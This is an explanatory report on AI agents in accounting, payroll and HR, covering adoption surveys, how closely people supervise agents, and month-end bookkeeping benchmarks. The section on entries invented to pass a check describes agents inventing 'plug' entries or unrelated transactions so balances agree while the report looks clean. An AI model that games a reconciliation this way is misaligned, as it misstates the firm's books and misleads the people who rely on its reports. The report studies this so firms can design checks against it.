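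Investors have doubts about the incumbents as well. VentureBeat reports that shares of Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow fell steeply after Anthropic announced Cowork. Salesforce's shares rallied in February, when Anthropic named the company as a partner.

Agents can also reach office staff through tools built for programmers. At Epic, which makes medical-records software, non-developers account for over half the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Support and implementation staff took it up in ways the company had not expected. If this is common, agents first became established in software development and spread from there, which counts against the usage claim.

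### One faulty update, thousands of payrolls

Intuit's tax change reached all its remaining payroll customers on the same date, and a faulty agent update could spread just as widely. Consider a payroll vendor with 500,000 customers, as many as Gusto has. The other inputs in this example are assumptions. Suppose an update makes the vendor's agent leave out the second pay rate of anyone who works two jobs at the same firm, and 2% of customers, or 10,000 firms, have such staff. If those firms pay every two weeks, spread evenly over ten working days, 1,000 of them run payroll each day. If the vendor takes three working days to find and withdraw the update, its agent will have drafted wrong payrolls for 3,000 firms. With three affected employees at each, 9,000 paychecks are wrong. If the person approving the payroll notices the error at half the firms, 4,500 wrong paychecks still go out.

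The vendor is also better placed than any one customer to notice a problem. Wexley would see a few odd payslips and might blame a timesheet error. If one affected firm in a hundred complained, the vendor would get ten similar reports on the first day.

Releasing the update to 5% of customers first would reduce the damage but delay the warning. Only 50 affected firms would run payroll each day, so at the same rate of complaint the vendor would wait about two days for its first report. The vendor could catch errors sooner by checking the data itself, for example by comparing each draft payroll with the firm's previous one. ADP already sells an agent that looks for inconsistencies in payroll data.

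An accounting firm can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If it gives one agent a wrong instruction and uses that agent for 80 clients, all 80 sets of books may contain the error, and the software vendor may not notice anything unusual.

In the QuickBooks thread *how can I turn off all AI agents*, a user complained that card payments were posting automatically to the wrong customers when two customers owed the same amount. Reconciliation doesn't catch this mistake, just as it doesn't catch rent charged to repairs. Only someone who knows which customer paid can find it, perhaps when a customer who has already paid gets a reminder.

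Intuit has since improved its matching for all users, ranking suggested matches by confidence and flagging possible duplicates before the user posts them. Intuit's *Release Toolkit Summer 2026* (2026) describes new color-coded signals for the automatic matches that most need review. These warnings help with new transactions, but a duplicate already in the ledger stays there until somebody at the firm finds it.

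The vendor can withdraw a bad update in an afternoon, but wages already paid are hard to recover, and correcting a wrong tax filing takes even longer. In the thread about Intuit's tax change, a user who prepares payroll taxes for clients had been waiting eight months for a refund on an amended Form 941, the quarterly federal payroll tax return.

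## How much office work agents do and how closely people supervise them

Agents do far more work in software development than in accounting, payroll or HR, according to the largest study that separates these fields. Surveys suggest that firms also use AI in general more for sales and planning than for bookkeeping. Researchers have measured how often programmers let a coding agent act without approval, but none of the large studies reports this for agents that post accounting entries or pay employees and suppliers.

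### What firms report to the Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each one to respond every 12 weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, it added questions about AI in 15 business functions, including finance and HR (Grundy and Breaux, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten. If firms that use AI were more likely to reply, the results overstate its use.

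*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms had used AI in a business function. The share rises to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Among the firms using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT, and 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

Since IT ranks third, at most 41% of AI-using firms use AI in accounting. The share is probably much lower in HR, where AI is "barely present" according to an analysis of the same survey by WeWork, the office-space company.

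LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs*, another analysis of the survey, found that 36.5% of the firms expecting to use AI within six months planned to use it in finance and accounting and 21.6% in HR, compared with 62.8% in sales and marketing. Only about 22% of all firms expected to use AI, so these shares come to roughly 8%, 5% and 14% of American firms.

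WeWork's figures for sales and marketing, 14.3% now and 62.8% in the next six months, may not be directly comparable. The first appears to be a share of all firms and the second a share of firms planning to use AI, so firms may have expected hardly any growth rather than a fourfold rise.

The Bureau also asked about AI of any kind, so a firm whose bookkeeper asks a chatbot how to record a lease counts the same as one whose agent posts entries all night. An owner whose QuickBooks subscription includes an agent may not think of it as AI and may answer no. Most AI-using firms seem to be getting help rather than delegating, since 66% use AI only to support tasks. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, reports that nationally, 16.1% of AI-using firms replaced existing software or equipment with AI and 10.1% replaced an employee's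 task.

The share of businesses using AI in the Census survey rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey ending October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a healthcare AI consultancy. Among firms with 100 to 249 employees, which would include Wexley, the average over the latest six surveys was 33.5%, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). These figures cover whole firms and do not separate accounting from sales.

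Payment records give a higher number, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The gap with the Census probably reflects differences in both the firms covered and the question asked. Payments are also a poor guide to the use of back-office agents. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* warns that the bank's own payment data miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Such data would not count a firm whose only agent came with its accounting program.

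### What finance executives report

Surveys of finance departments find much more AI use than the Census does. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* describes a late-2024 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 71% of 2,900 companies used AI in corporate finance to some degree and 41% to a moderate or large degree. But when Deloitte, another accounting firm, polled finance and accounting workers in 2025, only 13.5% of their firms were using agents. The two surveys covered different people, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much of this AI is agents. Both are also old for this field.

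*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. More than half said their firms had already invested in AI. Among executives at firms that had not, 42% said the technology was too immature and 36% said their staff were not trained to use it. These executives run the back office, but the survey asked about investment across the whole firm, so the answers do not show how much was spent there.

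They found that firms' productivity gains from AI were most closely associated with the aims of developing better products and reaching customers, more than with cutting costs, which is a reason to expect firms to put AI into sales and product work first. But the executives also expected routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points as a share of employment over three years, mostly at large firms, which points toward back-office use. At a firm that kept 1,000 employees, the drop would be just over 20 clerical jobs. The forecast is weak evidence about what agents do now, partly because clerical work includes a lot besides bookkeeping.

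*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but the executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

### Where agents take their actions

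Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts tool calls instead of firms. An agent makes a tool call when it opens a file, runs a program or looks up a supplier. The paper uses a random sample of 998,481 calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its Claude models. Claude classified each call, and nearly 50% were for software engineering.

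SMEPilot (2026), a website about AI for smaller businesses, lists the shares for other fields.

| Field | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 49.7% |
| Back-office automation | 9.1% |
| Sales and customer records | 4.3% |
| Accounting and finance | 4.0% |
| Data analysis | 3.5% |
| Customer support | 2.2% |
| Online retail | 1.3% |

The finance figure is consistent with Anthropic's own text, which lists finance among several fields that each account for no more than a few percentage points. The text does not mention back-office automation, so the 9.1% relies on SMEPilot's account. "Back-office automation" is also a vague label that could cover data entry for any department.

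If the 9.1% is right, back-office automation and finance together make up 13.1% of calls, about a quarter of software's share. On that figure, the back office is still the largest field after software, ahead of sales and customer service. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is exaggerated, since half of the calls were outside software.

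Counting tool calls also gives more weight to jobs with many steps, as Anthropic points out. A coding agent may read, edit and test the same files dozens of times, while an agent drafting an invoice may need only a few calls. Coding accounts for 3.8 times as many calls in the sample as back-office work (49.7 divided by 13.1). If the average coding job takes more than 3.8 times as many calls as the average back-office job, agents in the sample completed more back-office jobs than coding jobs. That is plausible, but nobody can check it from this study because Anthropic cannot link separate calls into jobs.

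The study also covers only one company's models, so it leaves out supplier-payment agents that run on other developers' models, as well as ordinary payroll software. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index found that API customers used Claude more for coding and for office and administrative tasks than chat app users did. Customers were automating a task in 77% of business uses of the API, compared with about half of uses in the chat app. But a program that sends Claude an invoice and gets back the supplier's name also counts as automation, even though Claude cannot pay the invoice.

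These figures can go out of date quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary chat produced nearly all the text generated by ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, in the period it studied, which ended in March 2026. By June, OpenAI's agent, Codex, generated 64% of enterprise customers' output, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). Codex's share of requests may have been lower, because agents produce long outputs, but studies that end in early 2026 probably understate how much agents do today.

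Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT messages to job titles at 1,764 organizations, six months after each had signed up. At the average firm, finance and accounting staff made up about 5% of weekly users, compared with 11% for engineers and other technical staff. The researchers did not know how many accountants each firm employed, so they could not tell whether accountants used ChatGPT more or less than their colleagues. Many users did financial and tax tasks at least once a week, but these tasks made up a fairly small share of messages.

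The newer figures on agents show how fast use grew but not how many users there were at the start. OpenAI reports that between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users grew to 41 times its February level in recruiting and 5 times in engineering. If, for example, 100 recruiters and 20,000 engineers used Codex in February, recruiting would have gained 4,000 users and engineering 80,000, despite engineering's slower growth. Recruiting is part of HR, but recruiters mostly find and contact candidates, and OpenAI gives no figure for accounting or payroll.

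### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a need for human approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude's classification errors make the 73% an upper bound on human involvement. Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The figure may also miss some involvement, because an agent that looks unsupervised may hand its work to a clerk in another program, where Anthropic cannot see it. Involvement is also a looser condition than approval. A person who asks an agent to pay five invoices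 is involved, even if the agent then pays the wrong supplier.

The 0.8% figure probably understates the risk in accounting work. A classifier might well label a change to a supplier's bank details as reversible, even though the payments that follow are not.

These averages also show almost nothing about finance in particular. Finance and accounting make up 4.0% of the calls, so the overall share with visible human involvement could be 73% whether people supervised every finance agent in the sample or none of them.

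Anthropic has much better data on Claude Code, its programming agent, because it can follow whole sessions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Among people who joined after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That could be right, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. On the public API, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

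Other measures show the same trend. Anthropic's staff intervened in Claude Code's work 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though the typical run still lasted about 45 seconds. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that people spend an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code.

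Accountants may not loosen their supervision in the same way. Anthropic doubts that other fields will simply repeat the pattern, because a programmer can run code to see if it works, whereas checking an agent's work in finance may take a lot of effort. At Wexley, a test could confirm in seconds that a new order form adds up correctly, but no test can show whether a $4,000 bill was for a repair or a new machine. An accountant who approves such entries without looking may not find out for months that some were wrong, and so may come to trust the agent without good reason.

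Automatic approval also means something different in coding than in accounting. Much of what a coding agent does without approval is close to drafting, because it changes a working copy that programmers can test and review before they release it. An accounting agent that posts an entry without approval changes the system of record directly. Anthropic saw some agents installing fixes on live web applications, which is closer to posting, but it scored their autonomy at an average of only 4.8 out of 10.

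### What people do with an agent made for office work

Anthropic's other large sample, in *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), covers 1.2 million sessions with its office agent at more than 600,000 organizations from May 11 to 31. An automated system sorted the sessions into 20 categories. Business process and operations was the largest, with 33.4% of sessions, about twice the share of writing and other content creation (16.4%). Software development accounted for 8.7%.

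The leading category is very broad. It has no separate parts for finance, HR or marketing, and Anthropic says this is probably one reason it is so large. Its examples are combining scattered updates into one report, building checklists for new employees and reconciling spreadsheets. Reconciling spreadsheets could mean comparing a ledger with a bank statement or comparing two lists of conference attendees. Accounting, payroll and HR would have to make up nearly half of the category to match the combined share of software development and IT infrastructure (15.7%).

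Anthropic built Cowork for people who found Claude Code intimidating, and programmers mostly still write code in Claude Code. Software's low share of Cowork use therefore reflects how users divide their work between the two products, and is weak evidence about agents overall. The sampling could also understate office work. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it recorded each hour, so busy hours, which are probably working hours, are underrepresented.

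Even if every session in the category were accounting work, that would not show that the agents had authority to change the books. Suppose Wexley's bookkeeper exports October's ledger and bank statement to two spreadsheets and asks Cowork to explain the difference. Cowork finds the $25 bank fee and puts it in a report, but Wexley's books don't change until the bookkeeper enters the fee. If Cowork were connected to the accounting program and entered the fee itself, it would be posting. Anthropic's categories describe the kind of work, so both sessions would probably go into the same one.

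An error in a report can still do damage, for example if a manager delays paying a supplier because the report wrongly lists the invoice as paid. But the manager makes that decision and can check the report first, whereas when an agent posts an entry without approval, nobody has the chance to check it beforehand.

### Why the figures disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose that in one month a web developer at Wexley runs 10 coding sessions with an agent, each with 100 tool calls, while the bookkeeper runs 30 office sessions with 10 calls each. Coding accounts for 1,000 of the 1,300 calls (77%), but office work accounts for 30 of the 40 sessions (75%). The Census Bureau would record one firm that uses AI in two functions. If an agent inside the payroll program also drafted two pay runs, it would probably not appear in any of the three counts.

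| Source | Period | What it counts | Largest category | Accounting, payroll and HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey (Bonney and colleagues) | Nov 2025 to Feb 2026 | Firms using any AI | Sales and marketing, 52% of users | Accounting at most 41% of users |
| Anthropic, public API | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool calls | Software engineering, nearly 50% | Finance 4.0% and back office 9.1%, according to SMEPilot |
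| Anthropic, Cowork | May 2026 | Sessions | Business process and operations, 33.4% | Not separated |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Up to March 2026 | Weekly users of ChatGPT Enterprise | Engineering and technical staff, ahead of executives | Finance and accounting staff, about 5% |
| OpenAI, Codex | Feb to summer 2026 | Growth in weekly users | Legal, 108 times | Recruiting, 41 times |

TechInformed, a technology news site, similarly warns against comparing OpenAI's percentages with the Census Bureau's. OpenAI sees only what people do in its own product, while the Bureau relies on one person's answers about a whole firm, including what other employees do with AI.

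### Usage, approval and commitment

These results count against the claim that agents are used most in the back office. Agents became common in software development first, and software still led by a wide margin in early 2026 on the only measure that separates it from back-office work. Firms also report using AI more in sales and strategy than in accounting or HR. Cowork's figures are the best evidence for the claim, but the category is too broad for them to be strong evidence. The back office may still come first outside software, though that depends mostly on SMEPilot's 9.1% and on what that label covers.

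The claim that agents will first act without approval in back-office software also looks doubtful. By early 2026, experienced programmers were letting Claude Code run without any approval in over 40% of their sessions, while most of the back-office products described earlier still wait for a person to approve their drafts. Coding's lead is smaller than this comparison suggests, because so much of the unapproved coding is closer to drafting an accounting entry than to posting one. There is no comparable figure for accounting or payroll, so back-office users may be switching off approvals faster than the products' default settings suggest.

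The claim that agents will first commit a firm's money and legal duties in the back office remains untested. Anthropic's sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10. If the trades were real, those agents were committing money outside the back office, but Anthropic could not tell whether anyone carried them out. It also left out tasks that only a few customers were doing, so a handful of firms could have let agents pay their suppliers without appearing in the results.

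Vendors are in a better position to find out. Workday could use its audit log to publish the share of entries its agents make with no user involved, and a payroll company such as ADP could do the same for wages and tax filings. Intuit could publish the number of entries its accounting agent posts automatically and the number that customers later correct.

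## Keeping the books and closing the month

The best evidence on AI bookkeeping comes from tests, because vendors have not yet published how often customers correct their agents' entries. In one comparison, the strongest models sorted transactions into accounts better than outsourced accountants did, but these models rarely finish a longer month-end task without a mistake. Mistakes also carry forward in a ledger, because each month starts from the previous month's balances.

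### From a bank line to a locked month

Suppose Wexley lets an agent post entries without approval in November. The bank's list of transactions shows $1,500 paid to Harbor Equipment Finance, a new payee. The agent first has to classify the payment, which means choosing the ledger account it belongs to. It can use the payee, the amount, earlier entries and the account the money came from. An Uber ride on the company card is usually staff travel, but the same charge paid from another account may be part of the cost of serving a customer. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) takes this example from Digits, a company that sells AI accounting software. Digits also reduced errors by preventing its system from suggesting accounts the client did not have.

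The agent then writes the journal entry. Unlike a rent payment, a loan payment needs two debits, because part of it is interest and the rest repays the loan. Some entries don't match any line on the bank statement. For example, Wexley used electricity in November, but the bill will not come until December, so the agent has to estimate the cost and enter it as an accrual.

Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* explains how to reconcile accounts with Cowork. The user can ask for a report, correcting journal entries or both. The entries are harder for the agent because it must find each difference and also decide what caused it.

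*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes specialized agents that divide the work of the monthly close in a large enterprise. One prepares accruals, another handles depreciation, and others clear open items or match charges between companies in the same group. The paper reports that the journal-entry agent made processing 70% faster for entries that no person touches, but this figure doesn't measure whether the entries are correct.

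The standard checks catch some of an agent's possible mistakes and miss others.

| Mistake in Wexley's books | Do debits equal credits? | Does the ledger agree with the bank? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiting rent $780 and crediting cash $870 | No | No | The accounting program rejects the entry |
| Recording a $2,000 payment twice | Yes | No | Bank reconciliation |
| Charging rent to repairs | Yes | Yes | Comparing the repairs account with earlier months |
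| Putting November's electricity in December | Yes | Yes | A list of bills that arrive every month |
| Charging an owner's family dinner to travel | Yes | Yes | Asking what the dinner was for |

Fixed rules can find the first two mistakes. The last two resemble errors that Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted in synthetic Brazilian company books because their rules engine could not detect them. They add that someone could, in principle, write a rule for each. But a rule for the dinner would need a record of who was at the table, and the ledger does not contain one.

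An accounting error can itself make a reconciliation agree. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its month-end tasks for AI models. A fictional law firm pays some costs for its clients and later recovers them, so it should record those costs as an asset. Instead, it had charged $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees to an expense account. As a result, the firm's list of these advances and the matching account in its accounting program both showed $0.00. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared the two and reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document that showed how to treat them. A firm that accepted its answer would understate its profit by $23,500 and might forget to claim the money back.

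### How one wrong entry becomes twelve

Wexley bought a forklift with a loan from Harbor Equipment Finance. Suppose $1,300 of each $1,500 monthly payment repays principal and $200 is interest. The agent posts the whole payment to equipment rental because the lender's name includes "equipment" and the payment is a round monthly sum.

In December the agent finds an earlier payment of the same amount to the same payee, so it records the new one the same way. A well-designed agent might have flagged the first entry, which was a guess about an unknown name, but the second looks nearly certain because it has a precedent. Many products ask people to review only uncertain items, and in those products a person becomes less likely to see the error each time the agent repeats it. After 12 payments, Wexley has recorded $15,600 of loan repayments as expenses, so its profit is $15,600 too low and the ledger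 still shows the full loan.

Somebody could find the forklift error in minutes by comparing the loan account with the lender's statement, which is why accountants reconcile more than the bank account. Rent charged to repairs can't be checked this way, because no outside party sends Wexley a statement of its repair costs. If the earlier months are locked by the time somebody notices the forklift error, the accountant normally puts the whole correction into the current month, which makes that month's profit look $15,600 better than it was. Somebody must also change what the agent learned, or it will post the 13th payment to equipment rental as well.

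Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, saw models' errors build up over time in AccountingBench, a test it published in July 2025. Models had to close a year of monthly books for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant. The strongest models were above 95% accuracy at first, and typically within 1% of the accountant after one month, but later fell below 85%, with balances off by about half a million dollars. Public Accountant reports that models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then struggled to undo the damage and gave up.

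Those models are now well over a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The way the errors grew is still relevant, because a better model also has to work from the entries an earlier model or a bookkeeper left in the ledger, including any mistakes.

Small error rates add up even when no entry influences another. If an agent has a 95% chance of closing a month without an error, its chance of 12 clean closes in a row is 0.95^12, or 54%. For a 95% chance of a clean year, it would need a 99.6% chance of a clean close each month.

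The requirement for a single entry is much stricter. If Wexley records 600 entries a month, the agent can get only about one entry in 11,700 wrong to have a 95% chance of a clean close. At 99% accuracy per entry, it would make six errors in an average month, and fewer than three months in a thousand would close cleanly.

Human bookkeepers don't meet that standard either, and they don't need to, because a $12 lunch in the wrong account changes no decision. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they come in runs because one wrong entry can become the precedent for later ones. The number of errors is therefore less useful to a firm choosing an agent than how much money they misstate and how many months they go unnoticed.

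### Entries invented to pass a check

An agent told to reconcile an account can finish the job dishonestly. Suppose a Wexley customer pays a $700 bill and somebody records the receipt as $560. The ledger now shows $140 less cash than the bank does. The agent can find the typing error, or it can report the $140 as unexplained. It can also post $140 to miscellaneous income. The two balances then agree, and the reconciliation report looks the same as if the agent had found the cause. But Wexley's income is $140 too high, and the customer still appears to owe $140 and will probably get a reminder.

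Penrose's models did something close to this, adding unrelated transactions to the books to make balances agree. People do it too, and accountants call such an entry a plug. A bookkeeper who plugs a gap usually knows it and may return to it later, but an agent may describe the entry confidently and leave no sign that the amount was chosen to fit.

One likely cause is that the agent is told to make two numbers match and is then checked only on whether they do. Inventing an entry is often the shortest way to make them match. An experiment in *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows a milder form of the same pressure. The researchers gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. They planted a contradiction in 230 of the 710 bundles, such as an invoice that did not match its own total. For those bundles,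 the correct answer was to name the problem and produce no balance sheet.

In a follow-up on a smaller set, software recalculated the balance sheet from the model's entries, showed the model where the two differed and allowed one revision. The share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three families of models. But the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictory documents. A message that assets are off by $2,800 probably leads a model to recheck its arithmetic when it should be checking whether the documents can be reconciled.

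The feedback was still useful for the bundles without contradictions. DeepSeek Chat reported a correct balance sheet 6.7% of the time, while the software calculated a correct one from the same model's entries 47.3% of the time. Agents that post into accounting programs don't need to add up the ledger, so the low scores for finished balance sheets understate how well they would do in practice.

One safeguard is to require a document for every entry, since an invented $140 would have no invoice, but this works only if something checks that the document supports the entry. In the same study, even when Gemini 3 Flash chose the right accounts and amount, it cited the wrong documents 52% of the time, and firmer instructions barely helped. It is a small, fast model that predates the best models of 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

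Having a second model check the first is also difficult, because the checker may flag correct books as wrong. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) altered numbers in some copies of financial statements from 43 large American companies and asked models which statements were inconsistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model wrongly flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered statements. A manager who got that many false alarms would soon stop reading them. One run raised no false alarms and still caught 79% of the errors when the figures were rounded, as they are in real reports, so a model can do the job. A firm would have to test its checker on books it knows are right before relying on it.

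It also helps to tell the agent that an unexplained difference is an acceptable result. Wexley could let its agent leave such differences open and bar it from posting entries solely to close them.

### What the 2026 tests found

APEX-Accounting, the source of the law-firm example, is the most detailed recent test of month-end work. Mercor, which licenses expert-written tasks for testing and training AI, built it with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. For each task, a model gets a short request and must find the relevant files itself, 7.5 on average. An AI judge marks each answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria. In a sample, the judge agreed with human experts on 97% of the criteria.

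Benchek and colleagues ran nine models on every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average, but no model fully solved more than 2.6% of tasks on all eight tries. A model with a 95% chance of solving each task on each try would solve about 66% of them all eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of tasks at least once, the most of any model. For 93 of the 160 tasks (58%), no model produced a full solution on any try.

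Experts and an AI judge also classified 74 failures from the three best models by cause. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and no failure came from misusing a tool. In one, Claude Fable 5 mistook a program director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 the donor had restricted. In others, a model worked out the right figure but dropped or contradicted it in the final answer. Better connections to accounting software would not prevent either mistake. When the team ran the models with software modeled on Ramp's internal tools, the average score rose by only 1.2 points.

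Larger budgets improved some models' results. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with a budget of $50, of which it spent about $32 on an average run. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four percentage points of that for about $5 a run. A firm with 30 such tasks in each monthly close would pay roughly $970 a month for Claude Fable 5 and $160 for Muse Spark 1.1, not counting the cost of checking the work.

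The test is probably harder than ordinary bookkeeping. Mercor kept groups of tasks on which three leading models had scored badly, which lowers scores. It also excluded tasks in which the model could ask someone a question, as staff accountants often do.

Newer models have scored higher. A later version of the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* put Claude Opus 5.5 first at 61.8%. Claude Fable 5 still had 56.4% there, so the tasks were probably the same and the five-point gain is real progress, though the margins of error overlap. Mercor has since cut the test to 100 tasks, and *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* gives 71.5% as the highest score. That score isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because Mercor doesn't explain the cut, and removing the hardest tasks would have raised scores without any better model. Mercor still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close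 the books", because the best ones fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

Other tests give very different numbers, mostly because they set different work.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Best result | Maker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchek and colleagues | 160 month-end tasks | 56.4% of criteria in July 2026 | Mercor licenses AI tasks; Ramp has an accounting agent |
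| Tumpati and colleagues | Build balance sheets from source documents | 46% exactly right | Academic researchers |
| *FINCH* | 172 spreadsheet workflows | 38.4% passed | None evident |
| DualEntry | 101 accounting questions | 84.2% | Sells accounting software |
| Pauli and colleagues | 251 finance questions and company reports | Microsoft's own agent most reliable | Microsoft sells the agent |

*FINCH* (2025), also called FinWorkBench, uses real files, mainly spreadsheets and emails from the failed energy company Enron. Its tasks include calculating, restructuring tables and checking figures, and a human judge passes or fails each workflow as a whole. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 44.3% of workflows with one or two tasks but only 23.5% of longer ones, which is consistent with small risks of error adding up across tasks. Only ten of the 172 workflows concern money owed to suppliers or by customers, and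 many of the rest involve trading, forecasting or budgeting, so the test is better evidence about analysts' spreadsheets than about bookkeeping. The best model it tested is also about a year old.

*FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where mistakes are easier to recover from. The agents looked up customer balances and supplier records, answered questions about public companies and wrote company profiles, all of which need only "read" authority and leave the ledger unchanged. The researchers work at Microsoft, and its Finance Agent beat general-purpose agents under time limits that Microsoft set. The researchers released the questions and scoring code, so a competitor can rerun the comparison.

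DualEntry updates its accounting benchmark often. In March 2026, when DualEntry called the benchmark independent, the best of 19 models scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. By late August, DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 led 42 models with 84.2%. ERP News reports that models exceeded 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* lists only 13 questions on classification, 13 on journal entries and 12 on the close, so a single question moves a category score by about eight points. DualEntry also sells accounting software, so it benefits if general-purpose models look good at simple entries and unsafe without extra controls. The result may still be right, since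 Benchek and colleagues also found that models struggle with longer work.

### Beating accountants and failing the close

In Digits' 2025 test, no general-purpose model classified more than 70% of 17,792 small-business transactions correctly. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* describes a later test, in which leading models, outsourced accountants and Digits' own product each classified the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers, and the models were more accurate than the outsourced accountants.

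*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with 12 licensed CPAs on simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. The CPAs, hired by Mercor, had an average of about five and a half years' experience and scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. It finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. The model cost $0.21 per criterion met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

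The same Claude Opus 5 scored 54.5% on the full benchmark. It made no mistakes that the scoring could detect on the four tasks, which were well defined and of medium length. The full set has more tasks in which the right treatment depends on a document nobody mentioned, or on carrying a figure correctly through many steps. Barton also warns that the tasks suited AI, since they rewarded searching files closely and following detailed instructions. One overlooked number could greatly lower a score, and the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. The task writers had expected junior accountants to average 30%.

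So scores of 56% or 62% on the full benchmark don't necessarily mean that models are worse at it than people. The accountants might score even lower if they attempted the whole set under the same conditions. But in a real firm they would not work under those conditions. Wexley's bookkeeper, for example, knows that Harbor is the forklift lender, or can ask the warehouse manager.

Accuracy on single transactions is also a poor guide to whether a whole month's books will be right. Suppose a model classifies 92% of Wexley's 600 transactions correctly and a bookkeeper working alone would manage 85%. The model is clearly better, but it still puts 48 transactions in the wrong accounts. Even closing the month without errors in 20 out of 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%. At that rate, the model would close 12 months in a row without errors about one time in six.

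Choi and Xie's finding that accountants who use AI close their books sooner is consistent with this, because people in their study were still responsible for the result. It suggests that the useful question for now is how to divide the work between people and AI. Theodoro and Theodoro tested several divisions on synthetic Brazilian companies, pricing each missed defect at the expected fine and each false alarm at the cost of investigating it. Both work at Avenza Cloud, an AI vendor, but their results were unfavorable to agents.

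In the first study, agents could run the rules engine at any point. In about 40% of runs, they used all 60 permitted steps without reporting anything. A flaw in the test also let the agents read a file that listed the types of planted error, so their scores were probably too high. The next version made an easy improvement by running the rules automatically before the agent started. The agents still did worse than a stronger set of rules.

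In a later study, adding an agent to those rules produced nine more correct findings and 123 false alarms. The cheapest arrangement used the model only to read scanned pages and pass the text to the rules. It cost less than rules plus an agent in 54 of 60 companies and never cost more. The study is labeled exploratory because one of its planned checks on the scoring failed. The rules also missed all 15 delivery stamps that gave the month as a word, which the agent read without difficulty. A programmer could fix that rule in an afternoon, but only after someone noticed the missed stamps.

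## Paying suppliers

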